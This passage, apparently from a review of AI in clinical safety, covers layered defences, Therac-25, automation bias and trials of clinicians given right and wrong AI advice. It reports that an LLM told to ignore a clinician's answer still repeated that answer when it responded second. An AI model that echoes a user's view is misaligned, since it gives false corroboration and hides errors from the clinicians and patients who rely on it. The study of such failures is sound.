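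Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model as a picture that people in different jobs can share, and they quote Reason's remark that he never meant it as a theory that an experiment could refute. That defence is fair, but a hospital deciding whether to add an AI tool needs to know which holes the tool will move, and it has to follow the information from layer to layer to find out.

### One false allergy entry, step by step

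The following case is invented.

1. A woman tells her family doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell, and that her brother takes it without trouble. An AI scribe, a program that listens to the visit and drafts the note, swaps the two people. According to the draft, she tolerates penicillin and her brother is allergic to it.
2. The doctor has a full waiting room, skims the draft and signs it.
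3. Three weeks later the woman arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. A second program condenses her record into a summary, which lists no drug allergies and mentions that she has taken penicillin safely.
4. A hospital doctor orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The decision support looks for allergies in the summary, finds none and shows no warning.
5. The doctor sees that the note, the summary and the prescribing software all agree, takes this as confirmation, and does not ask the patient.
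6. The pharmacist checks the order against the same record and releases the drug.
7. A nurse brings the first dose to the bedside.

| Layer | Source of its information | Could it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | The patient's own words, minutes earlier | Yes, by comparing the draft with what she said |
| Summary program | The signed note | Only if an older record listed the allergy and the program compared the two |
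| Decision support | The summary | No |
| Hospital doctor | The note, the summary and the absence of a warning | Yes, by asking the patient |
| Pharmacist | The same record | Yes, by asking the patient or her usual pharmacy |
| Nurse | The same record, and the patient in the bed | Yes, by asking before giving the dose |

Until the family doctor signed the draft, there were two independent sources, the draft and the doctor's memory of the conversation. Afterwards, every layer worked from a copy of one sentence, but the hospital doctor treated the copies as if several people had each asked the patient. Suppose that a note gets a patient's allergies wrong 2% of the time. If three people each asked the patient and made independent errors at that rate, all three would be wrong in eight cases in a million. If all three copied one note, they would all be wrong in 20,000 cases in a million.

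This false corroboration can also make people drop a correct suspicion. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper about engineers who use AI to look for hazards, suggests that an engineer will almost always keep a finding that the AI also made, but will doubt one that is missing from the AI's list. The paper is about engineering, and some of its figures are Siddique's own estimates, but the same thing could easily happen on a ward. A doctor who vaguely remembers the patient mentioning a reaction would have three sources against that memory.

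The nurse is the last layer that could stop the error, and the wording of the allergy question matters. Asking "What reactions have you had to medicines?" gives the patient a chance to correct the record. If the nurse asks "No allergies, is that right?", the question reveals the expected answer, and a feverish patient may just nod. Primed double-checks also reveal the expected answer, and they brought nurses little benefit.

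Apart from the scribe, every program in this case did what its designers intended. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes accidents in which no part fails. In one, a computer controlled a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. Just after a catalyst had gone into the reactor, as the computer was starting to increase the flow of cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

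Every part worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented this. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system and asks engineers to set and enforce limits on how its parts interact. In the allergy case, one limit might be that no program can add or remove an allergy until somebody has confirmed the change with the patient. Another program that checks the record for contradictions could also help, but extra safeguards introduce faults of their own. Leveson cites an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the part that managed the two versions, and none came from the control software itself.

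### How a new layer changes the people around it

An AI tool that gets its data directly from the scan or the patient avoids the problem of copied information. It can still weaken the layers around it, most simply by adding to the warnings that clinicians already receive. Suppose prescribing software shows a doctor 100 warnings a week, five of them about real errors. The doctor acts on 60% of those five and so stops three errors. A new AI tool then brings the total to 200 warnings, adding two about real errors that the old software would have missed. If the doctor now acts on only 40% of the warnings about real errors, the two systems together stop 2.8 errors a week, which leaves patients slightly worse off than with the old software alone.

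People may also make less effort when they know that someone or something else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan made the general argument in a paper on why more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Common-mode error is another name for common-cause failure, such as the false allergy entry. Shirking means that each person leaves the work to the others. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the system seems safer, as a hospital might if it gave junior doctors more patients once an AI tool was checking their orders. The essay *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) applies the argument to safety generally and adds a fourth reason.

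Even moderate shirking can cancel the benefit of a second check. If a careful checker misses 20% of errors, two careful, independent checkers both miss only 4%. If each relies on the other and misses 45%, they both miss about 20%, which is no better than one careful checker.

The evidence for Sagan's argument is mixed. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system with a growing number of guards supported two of the three hypotheses. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn proposed further ways extra guards could do harm. For example, guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that such effects had occurred at some US plants. But he pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a large benefit, and so might more AI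 checks.

Loss of practice is slower and harder to notice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators of industrial plants whose work had shrunk to watching a computer and taking over when it failed. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when it is rarely used. Yet operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

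She also mentioned a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire. If the same happens in medicine, early studies will overstate the long-term safety of AI tools, because the clinicians in those studies learned to read scans without AI. Researchers have begun to study whether doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI lose skill.

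Some people stay vigilant when a computer helps them. In an experiment that Bainbridge cites, the operators kept making every decision themselves, and performance got worse because they also had to check the computer. A hospital that tells its clinicians to stay fully vigilant and also review every AI output should expect some decline in performance unless it gives them more time.

### Therac-25: a safeguard removed

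Several of these changes were combined in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block an unsafe setting whatever the software does. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and left out some of this hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

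AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. The software contained serious errors, at least one of which was also in the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's interlocks had limited the consequences, so nobody recognised the error until patients had died. The older machine's record showed how safe the software and interlocks were together, but AECL kept only the software. A hospital would make the same mistake if it dropped its second human reader because an AI tool had caused no known harm, when that reader had been catching the tool's misses.

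The operators were also supposed to be a safeguard. They set up the machine by hand in the treatment room and then typed the same values at a console, and the software compared the two. Operators complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the values by pressing the return key. The check could no longer find mistakes in those entries, because a copied value always matches the original. This change played a part in several accidents. In *The Therac-25*, a review of the case 30 years later, Leveson (2017) calls it unrealistic to have expected operators to check each value carefully before pressing return. A doctor who signs a note drafted by an AI scribe is in much the same position.

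Fault messages were so frequent that operators stopped worrying about them. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. In Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator followed standard practice and pressed the key to proceed, four times in all. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. An operator in a different overdose case testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

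AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault but suspected a small switch. It changed the switch and related software and announced that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. A machine with these changes overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington, that December. When the hospital asked about it, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible and that no similar incidents had occurred.

A layer can disappear through a series of smaller decisions as well as through one large one like AECL's. Leveson describes how the owners of the Bhopal chemical plant in India postponed maintenance, cut staff and stopped refrigeration, one step at a time, until almost any slip could cause a disaster. The same could happen in clinics that introduce a time-saving tool. If an AI scribe saves each doctor an hour a day and managers fill that hour with appointments, doctors lose the time to correct its notes,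 even though nobody decided to abolish the check. Siddique expects that engineering managers who see an AI draft an analysis in minutes will similarly allow less time for human thought.

### Tight coupling and failures at many sites

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that two or more small failures will occasionally interact in a way that no designer foresaw, defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. Whether this leads to disaster depends on coupling, which is how quickly and directly a change in one part affects the others. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to notice a problem and contain it. Perrow regards serious accidents as unavoidable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because every added safeguard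 also adds complexity. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives another of his examples. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Much of medicine is loosely coupled. A doctor can repeat a test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week. AI tools can tighten the coupling when one program passes its output directly to another, as the summary program did in the allergy case. If a clerk had spoken to the patient and then typed the allergy into the hospital's system, the process would have been slower, but the clerk could have caught the error.

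Hospitals that share a tool can also fail at the same time. One tired radiologist affects one department, whereas a faulty update can affect every hospital that uses the product on the same day. The average error rate may still be lower than before, but the errors happen together, and neighbouring hospitals cannot help because they have the same problem. An outage is harder to manage if staff are out of practice at working without the tool, or if the hospital no longer employs enough people to do so. The 11 Therac-25 sites ran the same software, and for months users did not know about accidents at other sites. Because they had the software in common, they could have found the fault sooner if AECL had shared the reports.

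Dulac and colleagues think Perrow identified the right dangers but gave up too early, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy. Designers can also simplify a system, remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. A hospital could similarly try an update in one department first and keep a way of working without the tool. It also doesn't need to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the damage. Dulac and colleagues point out that ships carry lifeboats regardless of what might sink them. In the allergy case, a nurse who watches the patient after the first dose, with adrenaline within reach, could save the patient's life no matter how the false entry arose.

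### Can the clinician be the safeguard?

Regulators rely heavily on one layer, clinician review. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that a clinician review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. The paper argues that this approach moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. The approach assumes that clinicians already short of time and attention can care for patients and also detect the errors of a system whose workings they cannot inspect.

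In their example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and they may be liable for the delay if the AI turns out to be right. Even a doctor confident in the diagnosis therefore has reasons to go along with the tool. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Lancet article, describes human oversight as largely symbolic, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to a quick approval.

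Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, it cannot expect a person to judge which of those decisions are wrong. She called this "an impossible task". Her argument applies fully to a clinician who sees only the image the AI has read and who reads such images less well than the AI does. It is weaker where the clinician can examine the patient, order a different test or ask a question, because these provide information the AI did not have.

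Bainbridge's paper also supports the case for AI checks. She cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, and concludes that an automatic alarm has to do it. Clinicians search for rare events all day. Medical Protection (2025), writing about dentistry, lists stress, fatigue, workload and commercial pressure among the reasons people are already a weak point in clinical safety. An AI tool that checks every scan or order after clinicians have finished does not get tired, and it needs their attention only when its result differs from theirs. Critics of the clinician in the loop are mostly concerned with the opposite arrangement, in which the AI produces the answer and a busy person looks for its mistakes.

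Layered defences have also worked elsewhere. Airliners carry collision warning devices in addition to the separation that controllers maintain, and flying is very safe. In anaesthesia, doctors added oxygen and carbon dioxide monitors, and connectors that do not fit the wrong gas supply. Deaths fell greatly over the following decades, although better drugs and training make it hard to know how much of the fall was due to the equipment. These are good precedents for only some AI tools. An oxygen monitor takes its own measurement from the patient, and a connector that does not fit prevents a mistake whether or not anyone is paying attention. A program that looks for tumours on the original scan shares the monitor's advantage, but one that checks a prescription against an AI-written summary has neither advantage.

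Some would take the clinician out of the loop altogether. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform people who use the same systems. If so, human review sometimes makes good answers worse. But the article also notes that these tasks do not cover the breadth of clinical practice. They start from a written description of the patient, and in the allergy case the error was in that description.

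Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* sets out four conditions clinicians need to oversee AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The Hamilton operator lacked at least knowledge of the system, since the display showed no dose and the manual did not explain the faults. The thyroid doctor would need to know how often the tool mistakes cysts for cancer, and to have an employer who does not treat every override as a legal risk.

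Siddique recommends that the person complete an analysis before seeing the AI's, so that the person's search is independent and the AI can still point out what is missing. The clinician may still give up a correct answer after seeing the AI disagree. This order also saves clinicians little time, so a hospital that bought the tool to cut its workload will be tempted to show the AI's analysis first.

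## Controlled experiments: what clinicians do with right and wrong AI advice

Unlike a hospital treating patients, an experimenter can choose which cases come with wrong AI output and can have clinicians judge the same cases without AI. Experiments are therefore the best source for b, the clinician's error rate when the AI is wrong, which is the hardest quantity to estimate in the model of the aided clinician. They are a poorer guide to the net effect, because most of them include far more wrong output than clinicians would see in practice.

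### Computer prompts in breast screening

The early evidence comes from computer-aided detection on mammograms. In a British trial published in 2004, 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) examined films from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Each reader saw every case twice, once with a program's prompts and once without. The prompts did not significantly change average sensitivity or specificity, which might suggest that the readers ignored them.

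A group at City University London suspected instead that gains and losses had cancelled out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, gave each cancer a difficulty score, the share of readers who missed it unaided. They also scored each reader:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. A regression estimated how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without prompts.

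The program's prompts raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, or about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. Among the six most discriminating readers, prompts lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 89. The program had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

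There are good reasons not to rely on the larger figure. The researchers set the group boundaries after seeing where the effect was greatest, and an ordinary confidence interval (here 0.034 to 0.257) doesn't account for that. They also picked the six best readers by their unaided results, and people chosen for one good performance tend to do less well the next time, even if nothing else has changed. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unimportant because discriminating ability did not correlate significantly with sensitivity, but the correlation only narrowly missed significance. When they separated the cancers that the program had marked correctly from those it had not, they found no significant effect in either group. The reanalysis is more convincing as a warning that averages can hide differences between readers than as proof that prompts make the best readers worse.

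The same group had already tested the effect of wrong output more directly in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers who saw the program's output had such low sensitivity (52%) that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without it. The second group's sensitivity was 68%.

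| Program's output on the cancer | Readers who recalled it, with the output | Readers who recalled it, without the output |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, the figures for cancers with no mark at all were 33% and 54%.

Readers were not randomly assigned to use the program, so the two groups may have differed. Those with the program did somewhat worse even on correctly marked cancers and recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have needed stronger evidence before recalling anyone. But the gap between the groups was nine points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, and a higher threshold for recall probably does not explain all of that.

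The readers who used the program had all taken part in the earlier trial, where it had found most of the cancers. Nobody warned them that it would do much worse on the new set, and some did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the prompts had become more useful because there were fewer distracting ones. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have missed cancers because they stopped searching early when they saw no prompts, or because they noticed an abnormality but decided it was harmless when the program had not marked it. Requiring readers to finish searching before they look at the prompts would help with the first problem, but they could still dismiss an abnormality they had already noticed.

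### Eye movements when the AI misses a cancer

Eye-tracking can help tell these explanations apart. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and placed false marks on the mammograms of 14 healthy women.

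On cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also paused their gaze slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right place. Correct AI output did not change how they looked at the mammograms.

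The rate of pauses fell by only 6%, while the readers' sensitivity fell by almost half. The few missing pauses may have been the ones that would have fallen on the cancers. But the figures fit at least as well with readers looking at a cancer and dismissing it because it had no mark, and an average rate of pauses cannot rule that out.

The readers did better with the AI on healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when unaided. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had placed three marks on the images. The suspicion scores beside those marks were 35%, 35% and 10%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers. However, recalls fell among both sick and healthy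 women, which could also have happened if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round for some other reason. The design cannot exclude this because everyone read unaided first.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an earlier experiment with a more favourable result, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The two experiments' findings may reflect the same habit. Looking less at unmarked tissue saves time when the AI has marked the cancer, but it risks missing a cancer that the AI left unmarked.

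### Wrong categories and false alarms

A missing mark leads to errors of omission. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested errors of commission, which occur when clinicians follow a wrong suggestion. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings, which guides what doctors do next. Beside each image they saw a category presented as an AI's suggestion, though no AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

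| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are among the largest in the literature, but they do not measure how much automation bias worsens performance, though authors often cite them for that. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the experiment had no comparison with radiologists working without the AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been harder than the others, in which case some of the errors would have happened anyway.

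Without an unaided error rate, u, we also cannot say how accurate a real tool would have to be to help. For the inexperienced radiologists, a was 20.3% and b was 80.2%. If their unaided error rate had been 25%, the AI would have helped them only if it was wrong in fewer than 8% of cases. With an unaided error rate of 40%, the AI could have been wrong in almost a third of cases and still helped.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers called the arteries unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only seven of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

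Experience protected readers completely against false alarms in that small experiment and partly against wrong categories in Dratsch's. But the experienced readers in Taib's study still missed many of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. A likely reason is that an expert can inspect a false mark and see that it is wrong, but has nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, noticed the same contrast. She thinks experienced readers who are used to a good tool may not notice when a software update makes it worse, and she wants each hospital to test its AI regularly on cases from its own population.

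### Wrong advice from a language model

A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking again, but Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Wrong advice from an LLM may therefore be harder to catch, and its fluent wording may make it more persuasive, though Sánchez found no direct test of that.

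Trainees are again the most vulnerable to wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents received an LLM's estimate of the risk that a breast finding was malignant. They chose the right management in 84.0% of 150 assessments when the estimate was right and in 67.3% when the experimenters had made it wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among residents early in their training and held steady among advanced ones.

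In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 qualified physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted. One group saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other saw a set in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of both groups consulted the recommendations.

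Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Amoei and colleagues cite these differences as a loss of 14 to 18 points. Physicians in the group with errors still had sound advice on half of their cases, so they probably lost more than 14 points on the other half.

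This design has an advantage over Dratsch's because both groups worked on the same cases and physicians were randomly assigned to see wrong advice, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the gap. The physicians also did not have to read the advice, which is closer to how doctors use such a tool.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows only the ordinary effect of wrong information. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports them, in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. If they are right, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for much of what these experiments measure.

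The objection is about the cause, however, and a patient who receives the wrong treatment is no better off if a colleague's mistake would have done the same harm. A hospital that introduces an LLM adds a source of information that was not there before, and it needs to know whether the right answers outweigh the wrong ones. What the trial lacks for that purpose is a third group with no AI. Three invented scores for such a group show how much depends on it:

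| Score without AI (invented) | Value of right advice | Effect of advice that is wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | Gain of 12 points | Almost none |
| 79% | Gain of 6 points | Loss of 6 points |
| 85% | Almost none | Loss of 12 points |

In the middle case, a tool that was wrong a quarter of the time would break even if physicians reacted to each wrong answer in the same way. The published scores fit all three rows, so the trial shows that these physicians were susceptible to wrong advice, but not that the LLM made them perform worse than they would have alone.

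The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction is not enough for a hospital to assume that its doctors will catch an LLM's errors. It does not show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course. Sánchez notes that untrained physicians might have done worse.

### Explanations and traffic lights

Clinicians who are warned only that AI makes mistakes still do not know which answers are wrong, so researchers have tried to give them that information case by case.

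One method is to show which parts of an image most influenced the AI, usually as a coloured heatmap. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that Filippo Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The researchers shifted the AI's recommendation by one category in 30% of cases, making it wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw a shifted recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and in 17.8% with them. The rate fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

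Halving the rate is impressive, but the study design favored the heatmaps in two ways. First, they always came in the last round, when the radiologists had already seen the images twice. Second, the researchers altered the recommendation but apparently not the model behind it, so the heatmap would still have shown what the unaltered AI had responded to, and a radiologist could have noticed that it didn't match the altered category. When an AI itself makes a mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation and may match the wrong recommendation perfectly.

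Heatmaps did not protect the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues from wrong AI advice. Pictures of the interface in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), show that the supposed AI also displayed a heatmap, which readers could switch off. Sánchez is sceptical of explanations that a program computes after it has reached its answer, because they only approximate the model's reasoning and different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees that a heatmap shows where the AI responded but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises them to treat it as a reason to look again.

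A second method is to have other AI systems rate the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians, all with some training in AI, to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a "nudge". Three of the six cases again contained planted errors. The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three LLMs from different developers.

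The trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives the rules for the colours:

- Red meant that the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were completely confident.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those without it. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or substantial. Everyone in the nudge group received both the traffic light and the reminder that ChatGPT is fallible, so we cannot tell which of them raised the scores.

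The more important doubt is about the errors, which people had planted in text that ChatGPT would otherwise have got right. According to the registry entry, ChatGPT's own model was also one of the three that rated the result. Three good models should often recognise a planted error. They are less likely to recognise a mistake that LLMs tend to make by themselves, because different models err on the same cases far more often than they would if their errors were independent. The light could turn green on a shared mistake, and physicians who had learned to trust it would then be worse off than with no light. The nudge looks promising against errors peculiar to one model, but researchers would have to repeat the trial with errors that the models had made naturally to learn how it performs against shared ones.

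### Whether the clinician or the AI answers first

Siddique recommends that people finish their own analysis before they see the AI's, and Pesapane gives his trainees the same advice. The hope is that clinicians who have already reached an answer will be harder to sway. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports research in which physicians deferred more to an LLM's recommendation when they saw it before forming a judgement, particularly when it came with an explanation.

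Pesapane's experiment offers less support for showing AI advice only after a first reading. When radiologists saw a wrong recommendation after their first reading, they abandoned a correct impression for it in 33.9% of cases, only slightly below the 36.1% rate of following wrong recommendations shown first.

The fullest test is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of working with an LLM. Seventy American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work on up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case itself and then compare its analysis with the clinician's, listing where the two agreed and disagreed. Twenty-seven clinicians saw the AI's answer first. The other 43 answered first, using reference works and ordinary web searches, and could then revise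 their answers after seeing the AI's.

| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with usual resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for a patient, and were no slower. These results give hospitals little reason to make their doctors answer first.

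But this trial included no planted errors, and the AI alone scored 12 points higher than clinicians working without it. When the AI is usually right, clinicians who defer to it will usually benefit, so the order that encourages deference will look better. The same order would look worse on cases where the AI did badly. Such a trial needs both kinds of case to show which order is safer.

The 75% baseline is also an imperfect comparison, because it comes from the first answers of the 43 clinicians who later saw the AI. No separate group worked without AI from start to finish. The 43 clinicians then returned to every case and had to confirm or revise their answers. A second look can improve an answer even without help, and people who know they will get one may put less effort into the first attempt. Some of this group's seven-point gain may therefore not be due to the AI.

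An earlier trial with the same cases and scoring did have a separate group without AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to usual resources alone or usual resources plus ordinary GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. Sánchez points out that the confidence interval (from a loss of four points to a gain of eight) excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to a system they designed for collaboration. That may be right, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

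Seeing the AI's answer also made some clinicians' answers worse. Among those who answered before seeing it, the score for diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues say that whether to deploy such a tool should depend on how often these losses occur, how severe they are and how likely they are to injure a patient, but their trial measured only how often scores fell.

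The order affected the AI as well. The LLM listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the clinician's answer. It also listed all of the clinician's proposed next steps in 52% of cases when it answered second, against 24% when it answered first. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the trial, in 58 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

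If a clinician answers first and then pastes the answer into an LLM, the model may therefore just repeat it. If the answer was wrong, the AI's apparent agreement falsely corroborates it, which is what misled the hospital doctor in the allergy case. The simplest remedy is a program that sends the patient's details to the model without the clinician's opinion, stores the model's answer, and reveals it only after the clinician has committed to one. Both then work independently, so any disagreement is informative. Instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard, as the trial showed.

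### From planted errors to ordinary use

Most of these experiments used far more wrong output than a clinician would see from a tool in service.

| Experiment | Wrong AI output | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Missed 20 of 30 cancers | Other readers, not randomised |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | None |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 mammograms | Same readers, always six weeks earlier |
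| Heatmap experiment in Milan | 30% of recommendations | Same readers, always in the first round |
| Trial of wrong LLM advice | Three of six cases in one group | None |
| Trial of nudges | Three of six cases | None |
| Everett and colleagues | None planted | Half of the design: first answers of the group that saw the AI second |

Researchers have a sound reason to plant errors, since a good tool makes too few of its own to estimate b. With 28 errors, ten readers can show a clear effect. But the overall score then depends on how many errors the researchers planted, so it cannot predict what will happen in a clinic.

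Readers can be highly susceptible to an AI's mistakes and still find more cancers with it than without it. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers that the AI missed. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, so readers would have needed to gain 17 points on the other 26 to find as many cancers as they did without it. If the AI missed only ten cancers in every 100 in ordinary use, the same 32-point fall would make readers miss about three more cancers, and a gain of less than four points on the other 90 would make up for it.

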